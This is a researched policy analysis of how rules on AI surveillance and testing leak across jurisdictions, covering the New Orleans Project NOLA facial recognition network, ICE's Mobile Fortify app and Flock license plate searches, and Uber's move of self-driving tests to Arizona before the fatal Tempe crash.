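Bryan Lagarde, a former New Orleans police officer, founded Project NOLA in 2009. It now has about 5,000 cameras on homes, businesses and churches, which feed a control room in a rented office at the University of New Orleans. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) found that Lagarde added facial recognition in early 2023, after a local woman left the group $87,000. He has since said it started in 2022, when the ban may still have been in force. About 200 of the cameras can recognize faces, mostly in the French Quarter and other central districts.

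First, a business owner agreed to have a camera on the building. Lagarde compiled a database of faces, partly from local mug shots, and chose which people to put on a watchlist. Software compared the faces of people walking past with the watchlist. When it found a match, officers who had installed an app on their phones received the person's name and location. They looked the person up, went to the spot and tried to make an arrest.

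In 2023, Project NOLA said its database held more than 30,000 "local suspected and known criminals". The lists that trigger alerts are much shorter, with about 250 people in December 2025, according to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?*, an NPR story. Some were wanted by government agencies, and Lagarde had chosen others himself because he believed they were involved in serious crime. On busy days the system produces hundreds of hits.

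Live recognition tests everyone who walks by, so it carries a risk of false alerts about passersby that a search of one photo does not. If 50,000 people passed the cameras in a day and the software wrongly matched one in 10,000, it would produce five false alerts even if no wanted person were nearby. The real error rate in New Orleans is unknown. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*, said that neither the police nor Project NOLA had offered credible, independent evidence of accuracy.

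The city owned almost none of this system:

| Part | Who controlled it | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Project NOLA and the property owners who hosted them | Donors and hosts |
| Software and control room | Project NOLA | Project NOLA, from donations and fees |
| Watchlist | Lagarde | Project NOLA |
| Alerts | Project NOLA, through an app on officers' phones | Project NOLA, at no charge to the city |
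| Stops and arrests | New Orleans police | The city |

Project NOLA took in $806,724 in 2023, much of it from towns elsewhere that pay for its cameras and monitoring. Camera hosts pay a monthly "cloud fee" that starts at $20, according to Current Affairs' *"AI-Powered" Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*. The police department had no contract with the group but let it put cameras on city property.

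Lagarde says police could not search the system themselves or change the watchlist. But they could ask him for help. In 2024, a detective looking for a man who had snatched a phone sent Lagarde still images from a city camera. Lagarde used software that recognizes clothing to find better footage of the man, then used facial recognition to get a possible name. The detective found matching photos on social media and obtained an arrest warrant. Lagarde put the man on the watchlist. A few days later, the cameras detected him in the French Quarter and police arrested him. He pleaded guilty to theft.

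### The arrests and the missing records

The police report on the phone case credited Lagarde with helping to identify the suspect but did not mention facial recognition or the live alert. The Washington Post found that the cameras had played a role in dozens of arrests since early 2023, and that officers had left facial recognition out of most of the police reports it could examine. At least four of the people arrested faced only nonviolent charges. None of the cases appeared in the department's quarterly reports to the council.

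In its Facebook posts, Project NOLA claims at least 34 arrests. Over roughly the same period, the official route through the fusion center helped with one. The difference explains why officers liked the alerts, but 34 is not a reliable count. The city kept no tally. Lagarde says he posts only a small fraction of his successes, but David Barnes, a police sergeant who oversees legal research, said Lagarde sometimes overstates his technology's role. Nobody has published a count of false alerts, so the success rate can't be calculated.

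Some of these records are missing because the operator was private, and others because police did not keep them. As a private group, Project NOLA does not have to answer public records requests, and the council cannot make it explain who is on its watchlist. Danny Engelberg, the city's chief public defender, said it also has no obligation to share information about matches that could be critical evidence in court. A defendant may therefore be unable to learn how many other people the software confused with him.

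However, the police had to report to the council regardless of who owned the cameras, and officers could have recorded every alert they acted on. A draft revision of the New Orleans Police Department's *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations* (2022), a chapter of its operations manual, would require them to do this by logging each request to "any outside entity", with the name of the supervisor who approved it, the crime, the suspect's age, gender and race, and whether the request led to an arrest.

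The arrangement may also have weakened a federal rule. Congress has barred agencies from spending federal money on equipment from Dahua, a Chinese camera maker, because of fears about spying. Dahua makes the app that officers used, and several of the cameras look nearly identical to its products. New Orleans police have received tens of millions of federal dollars, but the spending ban might not apply to Project NOLA because the city paid nothing for it.

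### The suspension and the failed ordinance

The newspaper began requesting records about the alerts in February 2025. Police Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick then halted the alerts, first in the district that includes the French Quarter and later citywide. In an email on April 8, she told Lagarde to keep the automated alerts off until she was sure they complied with the law. She said one of her captains had spotted the problem during a review. Lagarde told Fox News that Kirkpatrick had previously assured him the alerts were allowed.

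The order turned off the app for city police, but the cameras kept running. Project NOLA's staff still received the alerts and passed the locations of wanted people to city officers by phone, text and email. Other agencies kept getting the alerts automatically. *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech* (French, 2025) reported in August 2025 that these agencies included the US Marshals Service, two other federal agencies and Troop NOLA, a state police unit that patrols the city. Kirkpatrick complained to the council about this "double standard".

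She wanted the council to change the law, and Green and Councilman Oliver Thomas proposed an ordinance that would have let police use live facial recognition to look for missing people and to investigate 49 crimes, from murder to purse snatching. Either the department or an outside operator could have run the system. The draft also required quarterly figures on watchlists, matches, arrests and accuracy (Biometric Update, *New Orleans debates real-time facial recognition legislation*), which nobody was producing for the private network.

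The draft barred the use of the data for immigration enforcement. But a new Louisiana law made it a felony for local officials to refuse certain requests from federal immigration authorities, and Councilman JP Morrell said he would vote no because a city ordinance could not override the state law. Thomas withdrew the proposal on August 21, 2025, saying the police needed time "to make edits" (Ravits, 2025, *Oliver Thomas withdraws controversial facial recognition ordinance in New Orleans*). His mayoral campaign told Axios that the ordinance needed further study, including of the new state law (*New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*). The proposal had not advanced by December.

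City police kept using Project NOLA in the meantime. Matthew Wollenweber, a privacy researcher, obtained emails showing that officers were still sending Lagarde photos of suspects in November 2025. In one, Lagarde told a detective that he had "reactivated your account", though it is unclear what the account allowed her to do. In an April ACLU article, *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, Stanley (2026) argued that the practice had probably continued into 2026. That is a reasonable guess, but Wollenweber had received no police records from after November. He also found no order telling officers to stop using the system.

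Lagarde said in December 2025 that he still ran searches for state and federal agencies. He also said he kept track of whom the city's police were looking for and sent them "unsolicited" tips. The network was still operating in the summer of 2026.

### May a private group do what police may not?

District Attorney Jason Williams thought the arrangement was lawful. He said a call from Lagarde about a crime was no different from a call from a neighbor who had looked out of her window. Kirkpatrick similarly compared it to a citizen dialing 911 after seeing a wanted person. These comparisons have some merit, because the 2022 ordinance allowed police to use evidence that someone volunteered.

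The comparison fits an unexpected phone call much better than it fits what officers did. Police do not usually send a neighbor a man's photo and ask her to watch for him, or install an app so that she can tell them, day and night, whenever he walks by. The ordinance might still permit a request about one violent crime, if a supervisor approved it. But continuous alerts about everyone on a list are hard to distinguish from the "surveillance tool" it prohibited.

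Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said the setup looked like a "shell game". He worried that police could avoid needing a warrant if "the community" did the tracking for them. The Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government, but it generally does not apply to private people unless they act on the government's behalf. The more often detectives direct Lagarde's searches by email, the harder it is to call those searches private. The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, opposed the 2025 ordinance on similar grounds, arguing in *Public Interest Law Firm Calls on New Orleans City Council* (2025) that giving police warrantless access to the network would be unconstitutional.

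Supporters mostly pointed to results. On May 16, 2025, ten men escaped from the city's jail, and Kirkpatrick said that facial recognition identified one of them the same day. Biometric Update's *New Orleans to vote on nation’s first real-time facial recognition policing program* reports that supporters credited Project NOLA with locating two of them within minutes. This is probably the best case for live recognition, since the men were known fugitives and police already had good photos of them. But the escape happened more than a month after Kirkpatrick's email, so police could evidently still get help from the cameras without the app, even if its speed had been useful.

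Lagarde says his system is more accountable than one run by the government, because hosts who lose trust in him can unplug their cameras. He also says he asks police for a case number with every facial recognition request. But most of the people the cameras scan, such as tourists on Bourbon Street, are not hosts and can't withdraw this way. Wollenweber found that staff had added people to the watchlist after finding them on an arrested person's social media. He also found videos of suspects in online folders that anyone could open.

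Kirkpatrick, who supports live recognition, agreed with the critics on this point. "You cannot control your privacy concerns through private enterprise," she said, and she wanted the city to run its own network. Agaro (2025), in *Project Dystopia*, an analysis for EPIC, argued from the same events that if police could not follow the modest limits of 2022, the council should bring back the 2020 ban rather than give them more power.

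Neither happened. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana, which had opposed the ordinance, said that without a clearer prohibition the city had "defaulted to a private model". The ordinance's defeat kept live recognition unauthorized, but it also kept the reporting rules from taking effect, which was a real loss for anyone worried mainly about secret use.

### Violation, leakage or both

The evidence that police violated the ordinance is strong. They received continuous alerts that it appears to forbid and left the resulting arrests out of reports that it required. The department has not conceded a violation. It dismissed Wollenweber's complaint about the officers who had emailed photos to Lagarde, on the grounds that their requests were not a "use" of facial recognition. If that reading is right, the ordinance barely restricts what police can get from a private operator. New York's policy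 leaves the same word open to dispute.

Leakage is harder to show because it requires showing that the ordinance caused police to use Project NOLA. City police had no live alerts to give up when the rule took effect. They had worked with Lagarde for more than a decade, and a bequest let him buy the new cameras. Officers would probably have accepted free alerts without the ordinance, perhaps more openly. In that case, none of the alerts count as leakage.

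The ordinance could still have pushed some searches to Lagarde, because detectives were frustrated with the official route and he was faster. But they complained about delays and the low chance of a match, which depended on the state's staff and photo collection as well as on the city's rules. Without the ordinance, the city might also have built its own live network, in which case Project NOLA took the place of that network. Kirkpatrick wanted one in 2025, but there is no sign of an earlier plan that the ordinance stopped.

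Kirkpatrick's suspension would be easier to study because it has a clear date and one private group handled the alerts before and after it. Suppose the app had sent city officers 100 alerts a month, and after the suspension they received 40 by phone or email. The suspension would have cut their use by 60 alerts a month. The remaining 40 would not count as leakage, because the same police would still be receiving them. If state troopers and federal agents then received 15 more alerts a month than before, the leakage rate would be 15 ÷ 60, or 25%.

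None of those numbers is known. The state and federal agencies "still" had the automatic alerts after April 2025, which suggests that they had them before, and only an increase in their use of the alerts would be evidence that the suspension moved it to them. Troop NOLA patrols the same city, so a trooper might use an alert to make an arrest that a city officer would otherwise have made. The suspension did stop the app's alerts to city police, at least for several months. The newspaper's story can't explain that, because Kirkpatrick acted in April and the story came out in May, though the paper's earlier requests for records may have played a part. There is no evidence of how much the suspension or the story reduced the overall use of the cameras.

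Lagarde has said he plans a website listing how many facial recognition requests Project NOLA gets and from which agencies. The website would show what the suspension changed only if its data started before April 2025 and included the alerts and tips that no agency requested.

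## Immigration enforcement in places with local limits

When the New Orleans police superintendent turned off live face alerts for her officers, several federal agencies kept receiving them. She had no power over those agencies, and neither would a mayor or governor. The US Constitution puts federal law above state and local law, and courts have long taken this to mean that states and cities cannot regulate how the federal government does its work. A city can ban facial recognition by its own police, and sometimes by local businesses, but not by federal immigration agents.

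Philadelphia tried to regulate federal agents directly by requiring them to display badges and remove their masks while on duty in the city. Law360's *Feds Win Bid To Pause Philly's ICE Agent Unmasking, ID Law* reports that a federal judge paused the law because it probably violated the Constitution by interfering with federal operations. If that reasoning holds, a city is also unlikely to succeed in barring federal agents from scanning people's faces.

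Cities and states have far more control over their own staff, cameras and databases. The Supreme Court has held that the federal government cannot order state and local officers to carry out its programs, a principle called anti-commandeering. In July 2025, a federal judge dismissed the Justice Department's lawsuit against Illinois, Cook County and Chicago over their limits on cooperation with immigration agents (ABC7 Chicago's *DOJ lawsuit against Illinois, Cook County, Chicago over sanctuary city policies dismissed*). A state can still overrule its own cities, as Louisiana has done on immigration requests.

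Local law therefore cannot limit face scans that federal agents run with their own phones and photos, but it can place some limits on searches of license plates that a city's own cameras recorded.

### Mobile Fortify

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people from inside the country, started using a phone app called Mobile Fortify on May 20, 2025. That date comes from the *AI Use Case Inventory*, a public list kept by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP).

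An agent uses the app to photograph a person's face, fingerprints or identity document. The app sends the images to CBP, whose software compares them with government records. Possible matches appear on the agent's phone with biographical details. CBP runs the matching software with help from the company NEC. ICE does not own the software and did not test it.

The user manuals for ICE's facial recognition app describe a search of 200 million images that can return a person's name, date of birth, nationality and whether an immigration judge has ordered their deportation, according to 404 Media's *Inside ICE's Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) later put the figure at 1.2 billion, perhaps because it counted more of the databases behind the app. Those databases include the system CBP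 uses to verify travelers, according to Biometric Update's *ICE's expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy*. The app can therefore identify someone who has only taken a trip abroad, whereas an ordinary police gallery holds mostly people who have been in trouble with the law.

US citizens can decline CBP's face check when they enter or leave the country, but they cannot decline a scan with the Mobile Fortify app. DHS keeps each new image for 15 years, with the location where the agent took it, even if the app finds no match, according to *Mobile Fortify* (2026), a guide from the immigrant rights group Just Futures Law.

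The DHS inventory lists the app as "high-impact" and already deployed, but it lists the pre-deployment testing, impact assessment, independent review and appeals process as still in progress. So agents were using the app on the public before the department had finished assessing the harm its mistakes might cause.

### Face scans in Minneapolis, Illinois and Maine

Minneapolis does not let its own police use facial recognition. In early 2026, DHS sent thousands of ICE and CBP agents to the Minneapolis area for Operation Metro Surge, and they brought the facial recognition app Mobile Fortify. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) wrote in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* that the app was integral throughout the operation. A woman observing agents from her car reported that an agent she had never met addressed her by name and told her he was using facial recognition (McCray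 Jones, *ICE Already Knew Her Name*).

The city estimates that the campaign led to 4,000 arrests, but there is no count of face scans. The arrest figure doesn't show how many scans there were, because agents scanned people they did not arrest and may have arrested many people without scanning them.

The best available number is national and comes from a lawsuit that Illinois and Chicago filed against DHS on January 12, 2026. They alleged that DHS had used Mobile Fortify more than 100,000 times since about June 2025, including extensively in Illinois, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*. That is more than 400 scans a day, compared with an average of about 70 analyses a day in 2025 by the New York police department's main facial recognition unit. Ten days after Illinois sued, Rivera, Markoff and colleagues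 (2026) reported in *Video shows immigration agents using facial recognition on minors* that agents had used the technology on teenagers outside a high school in Aurora, Illinois.

Minnesota officials filed a separate suit on the same day as Illinois. DHS called both suits "baseless", according to Smart Cities Dive, and a spokeswoman said agents had acted lawfully and that Illinois could not legally interfere with them (ArcaMax). In its inventory, the department argues that agents in the field often have little information about the people they meet and would otherwise have to check several systems. This argument has some merit, because an agent who can quickly confirm that someone is a citizen has less reason to detain them. But a false match could give an agent more reason to detain someone, and because testing is unfinished, it is unclear how often that happens.

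In the Illinois suit, the state and city argue that the federal operation violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves powers to the states, and exceeded what Congress had authorized. These claims do not depend on any local facial recognition rule. Judge Sara Ellis heard arguments on the government's motion to dismiss in September 2026 and scheduled her ruling for November 17, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security* (2026). At the start of November, the court had granted the plaintiffs no relief.

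In Maine, people who observe immigration agents have brought a class action alleging that agents identified them with phone tools that can scan faces and license plates (Biometric Update, *Class action challenges DHS use of facial recognition against protesters*). Court records from Maine show how ICE's data on a person can feed into CBP's screening of travelers (Kimery, 2026, *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*). A street encounter in Maine could therefore affect someone's next trip abroad.

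ICE also wants local police to have the technology. In September 2025, DHS launched an app, probably a version of Mobile Fortify, for state and local officers whom ICE has authorized to do immigration work. More than 1,000 agencies could get it, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026) described the plan as reaching thousands of officers. A city can probably stop its own police from using this version, unless its state orders them to cooperate with ICE.

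### How a plate search crosses state lines

License plate cameras raise the same question about borders as facial recognition, and their use is better recorded. Flock Safety, the largest supplier, has more than 80,000 cameras in 49 states. Each camera photographs every passing car, and AI software turns the picture into text that includes the plate number, make, color and details such as a roof rack or bumper sticker. Flock stores the text in a central database, where police can look up a plate and see where the car has been, usually without a warrant.

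Each police department that buys cameras has its own "network" and can keep it closed or let named agencies, its whole state or the whole country search it. An officer in Florida can search cameras in Indiana if the Indiana department allows it. The officer has to type in a reason, which appears in a log that the Indiana department can download. The log does not show what the search found.

In May 2025, 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* examined the camera search log of the police department in Danville, Illinois. Police across the country had made more than 4,000 searches at the request of federal agencies, as favors to them, or with a possible immigration focus. They gave reasons such as "immigration" and "ICE WARRANT". ICE had no contract with Flock, which runs the camera network, and got the data by asking local police.

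To prevent this, Illinois passed a law in 2023 that prohibits sharing plate data with police who are investigating undocumented immigrants or out-of-state abortions, according to Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* (2025). The Danville log runs from June 2024 to May 2025 (Reason), so all these searches came after the law passed.

### The Illinois audit

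Illinois's secretary of state, Alexi Giannoulias, who had pushed for the law, ordered an audit of Flock's data sharing at 12 local agencies in June 2025 (WAND). In August he announced that Flock had given CBP access to Illinois cameras, and he ordered the company to end that access. Flock said it had already paused its pilot programs with CBP and Homeland Security Investigations (another DHS agency) nationwide, according to an AP report in Capitol Fax's *Giannoulias audit shows Illinois license plate data shared with US Customs* (2025).

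Giannoulias called the sharing a clear violation of state law, but he did not say that CBP had been looking for immigrants. Illinois Times noted that the agency may have been investigating human trafficking or something else. The audit is good evidence that CBP had access it should not have had, but weaker evidence of how CBP used it.

A few weeks later, Giannoulias's office found that police in Forest Park had shared data with CBP through a Motorola system (Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Uncovers Forest Park Police Department Sharing License Plate Reader Data*), so Flock was not the only supplier involved.

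### Three ways into Washington's cameras

The most detailed study of these searches comes from Washington State, where the Keep Washington Working law bars local police from using their resources for civil immigration enforcement. Researchers at the University of Washington Center for Human Rights requested search logs and sharing settings from 48 law enforcement agencies that used Flock, and received records from 35 (*Leaving the Door Wide Open*, 2025). They looked for searches by Border Patrol, which is part of CBP, and for searches in which other police gave an immigration-related reason.

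| Type of access | How it worked | Washington agencies affected |
|---|---|---|
| Front door | The local agency's settings shared its network directly with Border Patrol | At least 8 |
| Back door | Border Patrol searched a network that had not explicitly authorized it | At least 10 |
| Side door | Police with access ran immigration-related searches, often for ICE | 19 |

Border Patrol searched the data of at least 17 of the 22 agencies whose logs the researchers list. It made thousands of searches between May and August 2025. Some of the reasons given, such as "narcotics trafficking", suggest ordinary criminal cases. Others were just "immigration" or "investigation".

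Most of the side-door searches came from police in other states. But on May 23, 2025, someone at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office ran two searches across 89 networks and listed "ICE" as the reason. The researchers concluded that this almost certainly broke Washington's law. Leander's police did the same kind of favor for Austin's, but in Yakima County the officer who ran the searches was the one bound by the rule.

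The distinction between front and back doors is little guide to what police chiefs intended. Police in Renton, Auburn and Lakewood said they had not known about the federal searches until the researchers told them, according to Government Technology's *Feds Searched Security Systems at Washington Police Agencies*. Yet Auburn and Lakewood were among the eight agencies whose settings shared data with Border Patrol directly. Someone in each department had apparently agreed to this without its leaders noticing, or without understanding the setting.

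Only the logs from Kittitas County, Mount Vernon and Olympia showed no Border Patrol searches and no immigration-related searches. The researchers suggested that these three agencies had avoided such searches by sharing only within Washington. That is plausible for Mount Vernon and Olympia, but the study's appendix lists out-of-state agencies in Kittitas County's sharing report, and the county's log covers only one month. Border Patrol also searched Renton's and Prosser's cameras, even though their sharing reports listed no out-of-state agencies.

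Flock disputed the study the day after it came out. In its *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025), the company complained of "many mischaracterizations and factual errors" and said the researchers had never contacted it. Arlington, Everett, Kent, Medina and Tukwila refused to release their logs, which could have settled parts of the dispute, arguing that the logs were not public records because nobody at their agencies had reviewed them.

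### State driver databases

A camera shows where a car has been, but police need a state's driver records to find out who owns it. In July 2025, a reporter at the Seattle station King 5 discovered that ICE and other federal agencies had searched Washington's driver database thousands of times, and that these searches had led to immigration arrests. The state then suspended 14 federal agencies' accounts because the agencies had not certified that they were following the database's rules. The University of Washington researchers pointed out that the agencies might therefore regain access by filing the paperwork.

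States can stop volunteering this data, but they may still have to fight demands for it. In August 2026, a group of states sued to block the US Department of Transportation from obtaining personal data on 17 million commercial drivers. They also asked a court to quash a DHS subpoena for the same records, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Unlawful Demand for Commercial Driver License Data* (2026).

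### What changed, and what later logs show

Flock began building state rules into its product before the Illinois audit ended. In July 2025, to comply with a new Virginia law, it ended all sharing between Virginia agencies and other states and required a case number for every search. It also gave California agencies a filter for searches related to immigration and reproductive care, according to Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?*. In August it put federal agencies in a separate category and said it would exclude them from statewide and nationwide sharing, so a department that turned on either option would no longer give them access by doing so.

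The cities of Renton, Auburn and Lakewood also changed their programs within days of hearing from the researchers. Austin and several other cities canceled or suspended their Flock contracts. Evanston, Illinois, canceled its contract, then covered the cameras when Flock reinstalled them.

Some newer state rules limit how long police may keep the data, which restricts all later searches, no matter who requests them. On September 30, 2026, Missouri's governor ordered police to delete records within 30 days, except those that are part of an active investigation. Wyoming lawmakers have considered a three-minute limit (Lartey 2026, *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech*).

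Flock said it had paused direct federal searches, and they seem to have stopped. The latest Border Patrol searches in the Washington study date from August 24, 2025, around the time of the pause. But most of the logs the researchers received end in July or August, so they don't show whether the pause worked.

In much of the country, police could still search other jurisdictions' cameras for immigration enforcement. A log from Ball State University in Indiana shows that Florida's wildlife police made 38 immigration-related searches in January 2026, each covering more than 5,000 camera networks. Florida had enrolled nearly 800 of these officers, whose usual work includes protecting endangered species, in a federal program that gives local police some immigration powers. Police from several other states appear in the same log, according to 404 Media's *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching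 Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE*.

Flock replied that its product blocks such searches where state law forbids cooperation with immigration enforcement, and that customers elsewhere decide for themselves. The Indiana log shows that searches for ICE continued after the reforms, but not whether any of those 5,000 networks were in Illinois or Washington, so it doesn't contradict Flock's reply. A log from Danville for the same month would be a much better test of Flock's claim.

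Later logs may also be less useful because Flock has made the entries vaguer and authorities have advised police to be "as vague as permissible" about their reasons for searching. A fall in searches marked "immigration" could now mean that officers are running fewer immigration searches or that they are recording a vaguer reason, such as "investigation".

Another route may not appear in search logs. Local cameras can automatically check passing cars against an "Immigration Violator" list that only ICE can add to (EFF). Maass (2026) found in *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* that police in Sparks, Nevada, use this list even though their public website names immigration enforcement as a prohibited use.

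### New activity or displaced activity

Minneapolis's ban almost certainly did not cause the federal face scans. DHS introduced Mobile Fortify nationally, years after the city passed its ordinance, and sent agents to Minneapolis to make immigration arrests. If the council had repealed the ban in 2025, those agents would presumably have scanned as many people, so their scans are new activity, not leakage. Residents may still feel misled if they thought the ban would keep the technology out of the city.

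A federal search can count as leakage even though the city has no power over it, just as Leander's searches for Austin could. For example, it would count if a Minneapolis officer asked an ICE agent to scan a suspect because the city's own police could not. There is no sign so far that this has happened.

The plate searches are harder to classify because state law covers the cameras. Searching Illinois cameras for immigration enforcement violates the law, which forbids sharing the data for that purpose, so it isn't leakage. If ICE lost access to Illinois cameras and asked Florida police to search cameras elsewhere more often, the extra searches would be leakage.

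The timing suggests that most of the growth in 2025 had another cause. Every search in the Danville log with "immigration" as its stated reason came after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Federal policy had changed by then, while Illinois had enacted its law in 2023. Even without any state law, ICE would have needed help from local police because it had no Flock contract of its own.

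Flock's cutoff of federal agencies in August 2025 is more likely to have displaced searches, because Border Patrol could ask local police to run the ones it could no longer run itself. The January 2026 log does not show how often this happened, because it covers only one month and does not indicate how many of its searches replaced direct federal ones.

Counting searches is also misleading when each one covers thousands of networks. The 38 Florida searches would create at least 190,000 entries if every network kept a log, so adding up departments' logs would count each search thousands of times. If Illinois withdrew all its cameras, an officer in Florida could run the same search on the remaining networks. The number of searches would not fall, but none would show where a car had been in Illinois. For a state trying to protect people on its own roads, the number of searches that reach its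 cameras is therefore a better measure than the national total.

ICE could also turn to its own technology, which includes a separate AI tool for scanning license plates, according to MeriTalk. If ICE used that tool more because a state had closed its cameras to the agency, the increase would be leakage, even if the state's rule appeared to be working in every local log.

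## Self-driving cars: from California to Arizona

Car testing is harder to move than a face search, which a detective can send to another city by email, because the company needs other roads to drive on. In December 2016, Uber shipped its self-driving cars from San Francisco to Arizona after California revoked their registrations. This is probably the clearest case of a firm physically moving an AI system to avoid a rule.

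Uber had started a pilot program in San Francisco a week earlier without the state's permit for testing autonomous vehicles. California defined these as vehicles that can drive "without the active physical control or monitoring" of a person, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber vs. California*. Uber argued that its cars did not meet this definition because someone in the driver's seat had to monitor them. By that reasoning, hardly any test car with a safety driver would have needed a permit, yet about 20 other companies had gotten one.

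During the standoff, a video showed one of the cars rolling through a red light. The public broadcaster KQED reported that the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) revoked the registrations of 16 cars on December 21, saying they "were not properly marked as test vehicles". The Associated Press first reported that California had banned the cars over safety concerns, then clarified that the reason was the missing permit (Fox Business' *Clarification*).

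### What each state required

The permit cost $150, according to ITS International. The Drive's *California DMV Revokes Registrations for Autonomous Uber Fleet* reported that Uber might have had one within 72 hours. The DMV's director had promised to speed up the application. The fee and the wait don't explain Uber's refusal very well, so the permit's conditions may have mattered more. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious crashes, later compared the two states' rules as they stood in 2019 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

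| | California, testing with an operator | Arizona, from 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Permit from the DMV, which reviews applications | Ordinary vehicle registration |
| Operator | Specially trained, in the car, driving or actively monitoring | Someone able to direct the car if necessary, inside it or elsewhere |
| Earlier testing | Required, in controlled conditions | No requirement |
| Paying passengers | Prohibited | No rule |
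| Reports to the state | Crashes, and a yearly count of disengagements | None |

A disengagement is a moment when the software hands control back to the operator or the operator takes it. Uber may have disliked reporting disengagements, but a spokeswoman declined to say right away why the company found California's terms unacceptable.

The Arizona Department of Transportation advertised the state's looser rules in its *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016), which called the state ideal for testing partly because "there are no special permits or licensing required". Governor Doug Ducey welcomed the first cars in person, although a state task force had not yet written any rules for them. According to This Is Tucson, he told reporters that the same insurance and liability would apply because the cars would have "human beings sitting in the driver's seat,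 just like any other car". His reasoning was sound as long as those people were paying attention.

### How much testing moved

Uber took 16 cars off California's roads and sent 16 to Arizona, so the leakage rate looks like 100%. But Uber had been testing on public roads in Arizona since August 2016, four months before the dispute, according to emails described in VOA's *Emails Detail Arizona Governor's Relationship With Uber*. Uber might have expanded there anyway. If it would have added six cars that winter without the dispute, only 10 of the 16 would count as leakage, and the rate would be about 63%.

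Some of the testing also returned to California quickly. On March 8, 2017, 11 weeks after the revocation, Uber accepted a state permit for two cars and 48 backup drivers. It was the 26th company to hold one, according to KQED's *Now, Was That So Hard?* (2017). Uber had given up its legal argument, but it had no immediate plans to carry passengers in the state.

Most of Uber's test fleet stayed out of California. By March 2018, the company kept 40 test cars in Tempe, a suburb of Phoenix, and employed 254 operators there. Not all 40 can be attributed to California's permit rule, because Uber had a permit by then and could presumably have applied to test more cars under it.

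### The death of Elaine Herzberg

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, one of the Tempe cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with one operator behind the wheel.

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then classified her several times, as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as stationary or as traffic moving along the next lane, although she was walking toward the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

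The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, preventing it would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. Uber had also programmed the software to wait one second before braking in such emergencies, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently for no reason. After that second, the permitted braking was still not enough to prevent a collision, and the software was not designed to brake hard just to make one less severe. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alarm and began slowing the car gradually. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

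The operator was supposed to handle emergencies, but her phone was streaming a television show. She had spent about a third of the drive looking down toward it, including most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

Uber had removed two other protections. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic brakes, but Uber disabled both whenever its software was driving. Uber and Volvo thought the two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. In the fall of 2017, Uber had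 also stopped putting a second employee in the passenger seat, which let it run more cars.

Investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors they listed were Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing." They recommended that the state require companies to submit a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and that experts review the plan before any testing.

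### What the move did and did not cause

The crash is often blamed on a race to the bottom, in which states compete for companies by weakening their rules, and this is partly right. Arizona attracted Uber by requiring almost nothing of it, and nobody in the state government reviewed how Uber supervised its operators. Uber's move also put more test cars on Tempe's streets, unless the company would have expanded there anyway.

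It is much less clear that California's permit would have saved Herzberg. The conditions the NTSB lists would have allowed a single operator, and they do not mention a car's factory-installed brakes. They require active monitoring, but Uber already prohibited phone use, and the operator had completed at least three weeks of training. The yearly count of disengagements would not have shown that operators were looking away. Critics cited by the NTSB thought the count might tempt developers to leave the software in control for longer.

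Uber was also testing in San Francisco at the time of the crash, and the rest of its 2017 Volvos ran the same software as the Tempe car. If the 40 cars had been in California, a similar crash could have happened there. The move had a clearer effect on who faced the risk than on how large the risk was.

Pennsylvania's guidance of July 2018 more directly addressed what went wrong in the Tempe crash. A company that wants to test above 25 miles per hour must either put a second operator in the car or give a single operator enhanced training. Members of the state's task force told investigators that the crash had significantly influenced them. Applying for a permit is voluntary, but all six developers testing in the state had done so, and officials thought companies valued the permit as a stamp of approval. This is some evidence that firms do not always look for the state with the fewest rules.

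The crash also stopped Uber's testing in places with stricter rules. The company suspended its cars in California, Pittsburgh and Toronto as well as Arizona, and then let its California permit lapse. Ducey suspended Uber's testing in Arizona eight days after the crash, and the company closed its Tempe operation in May.

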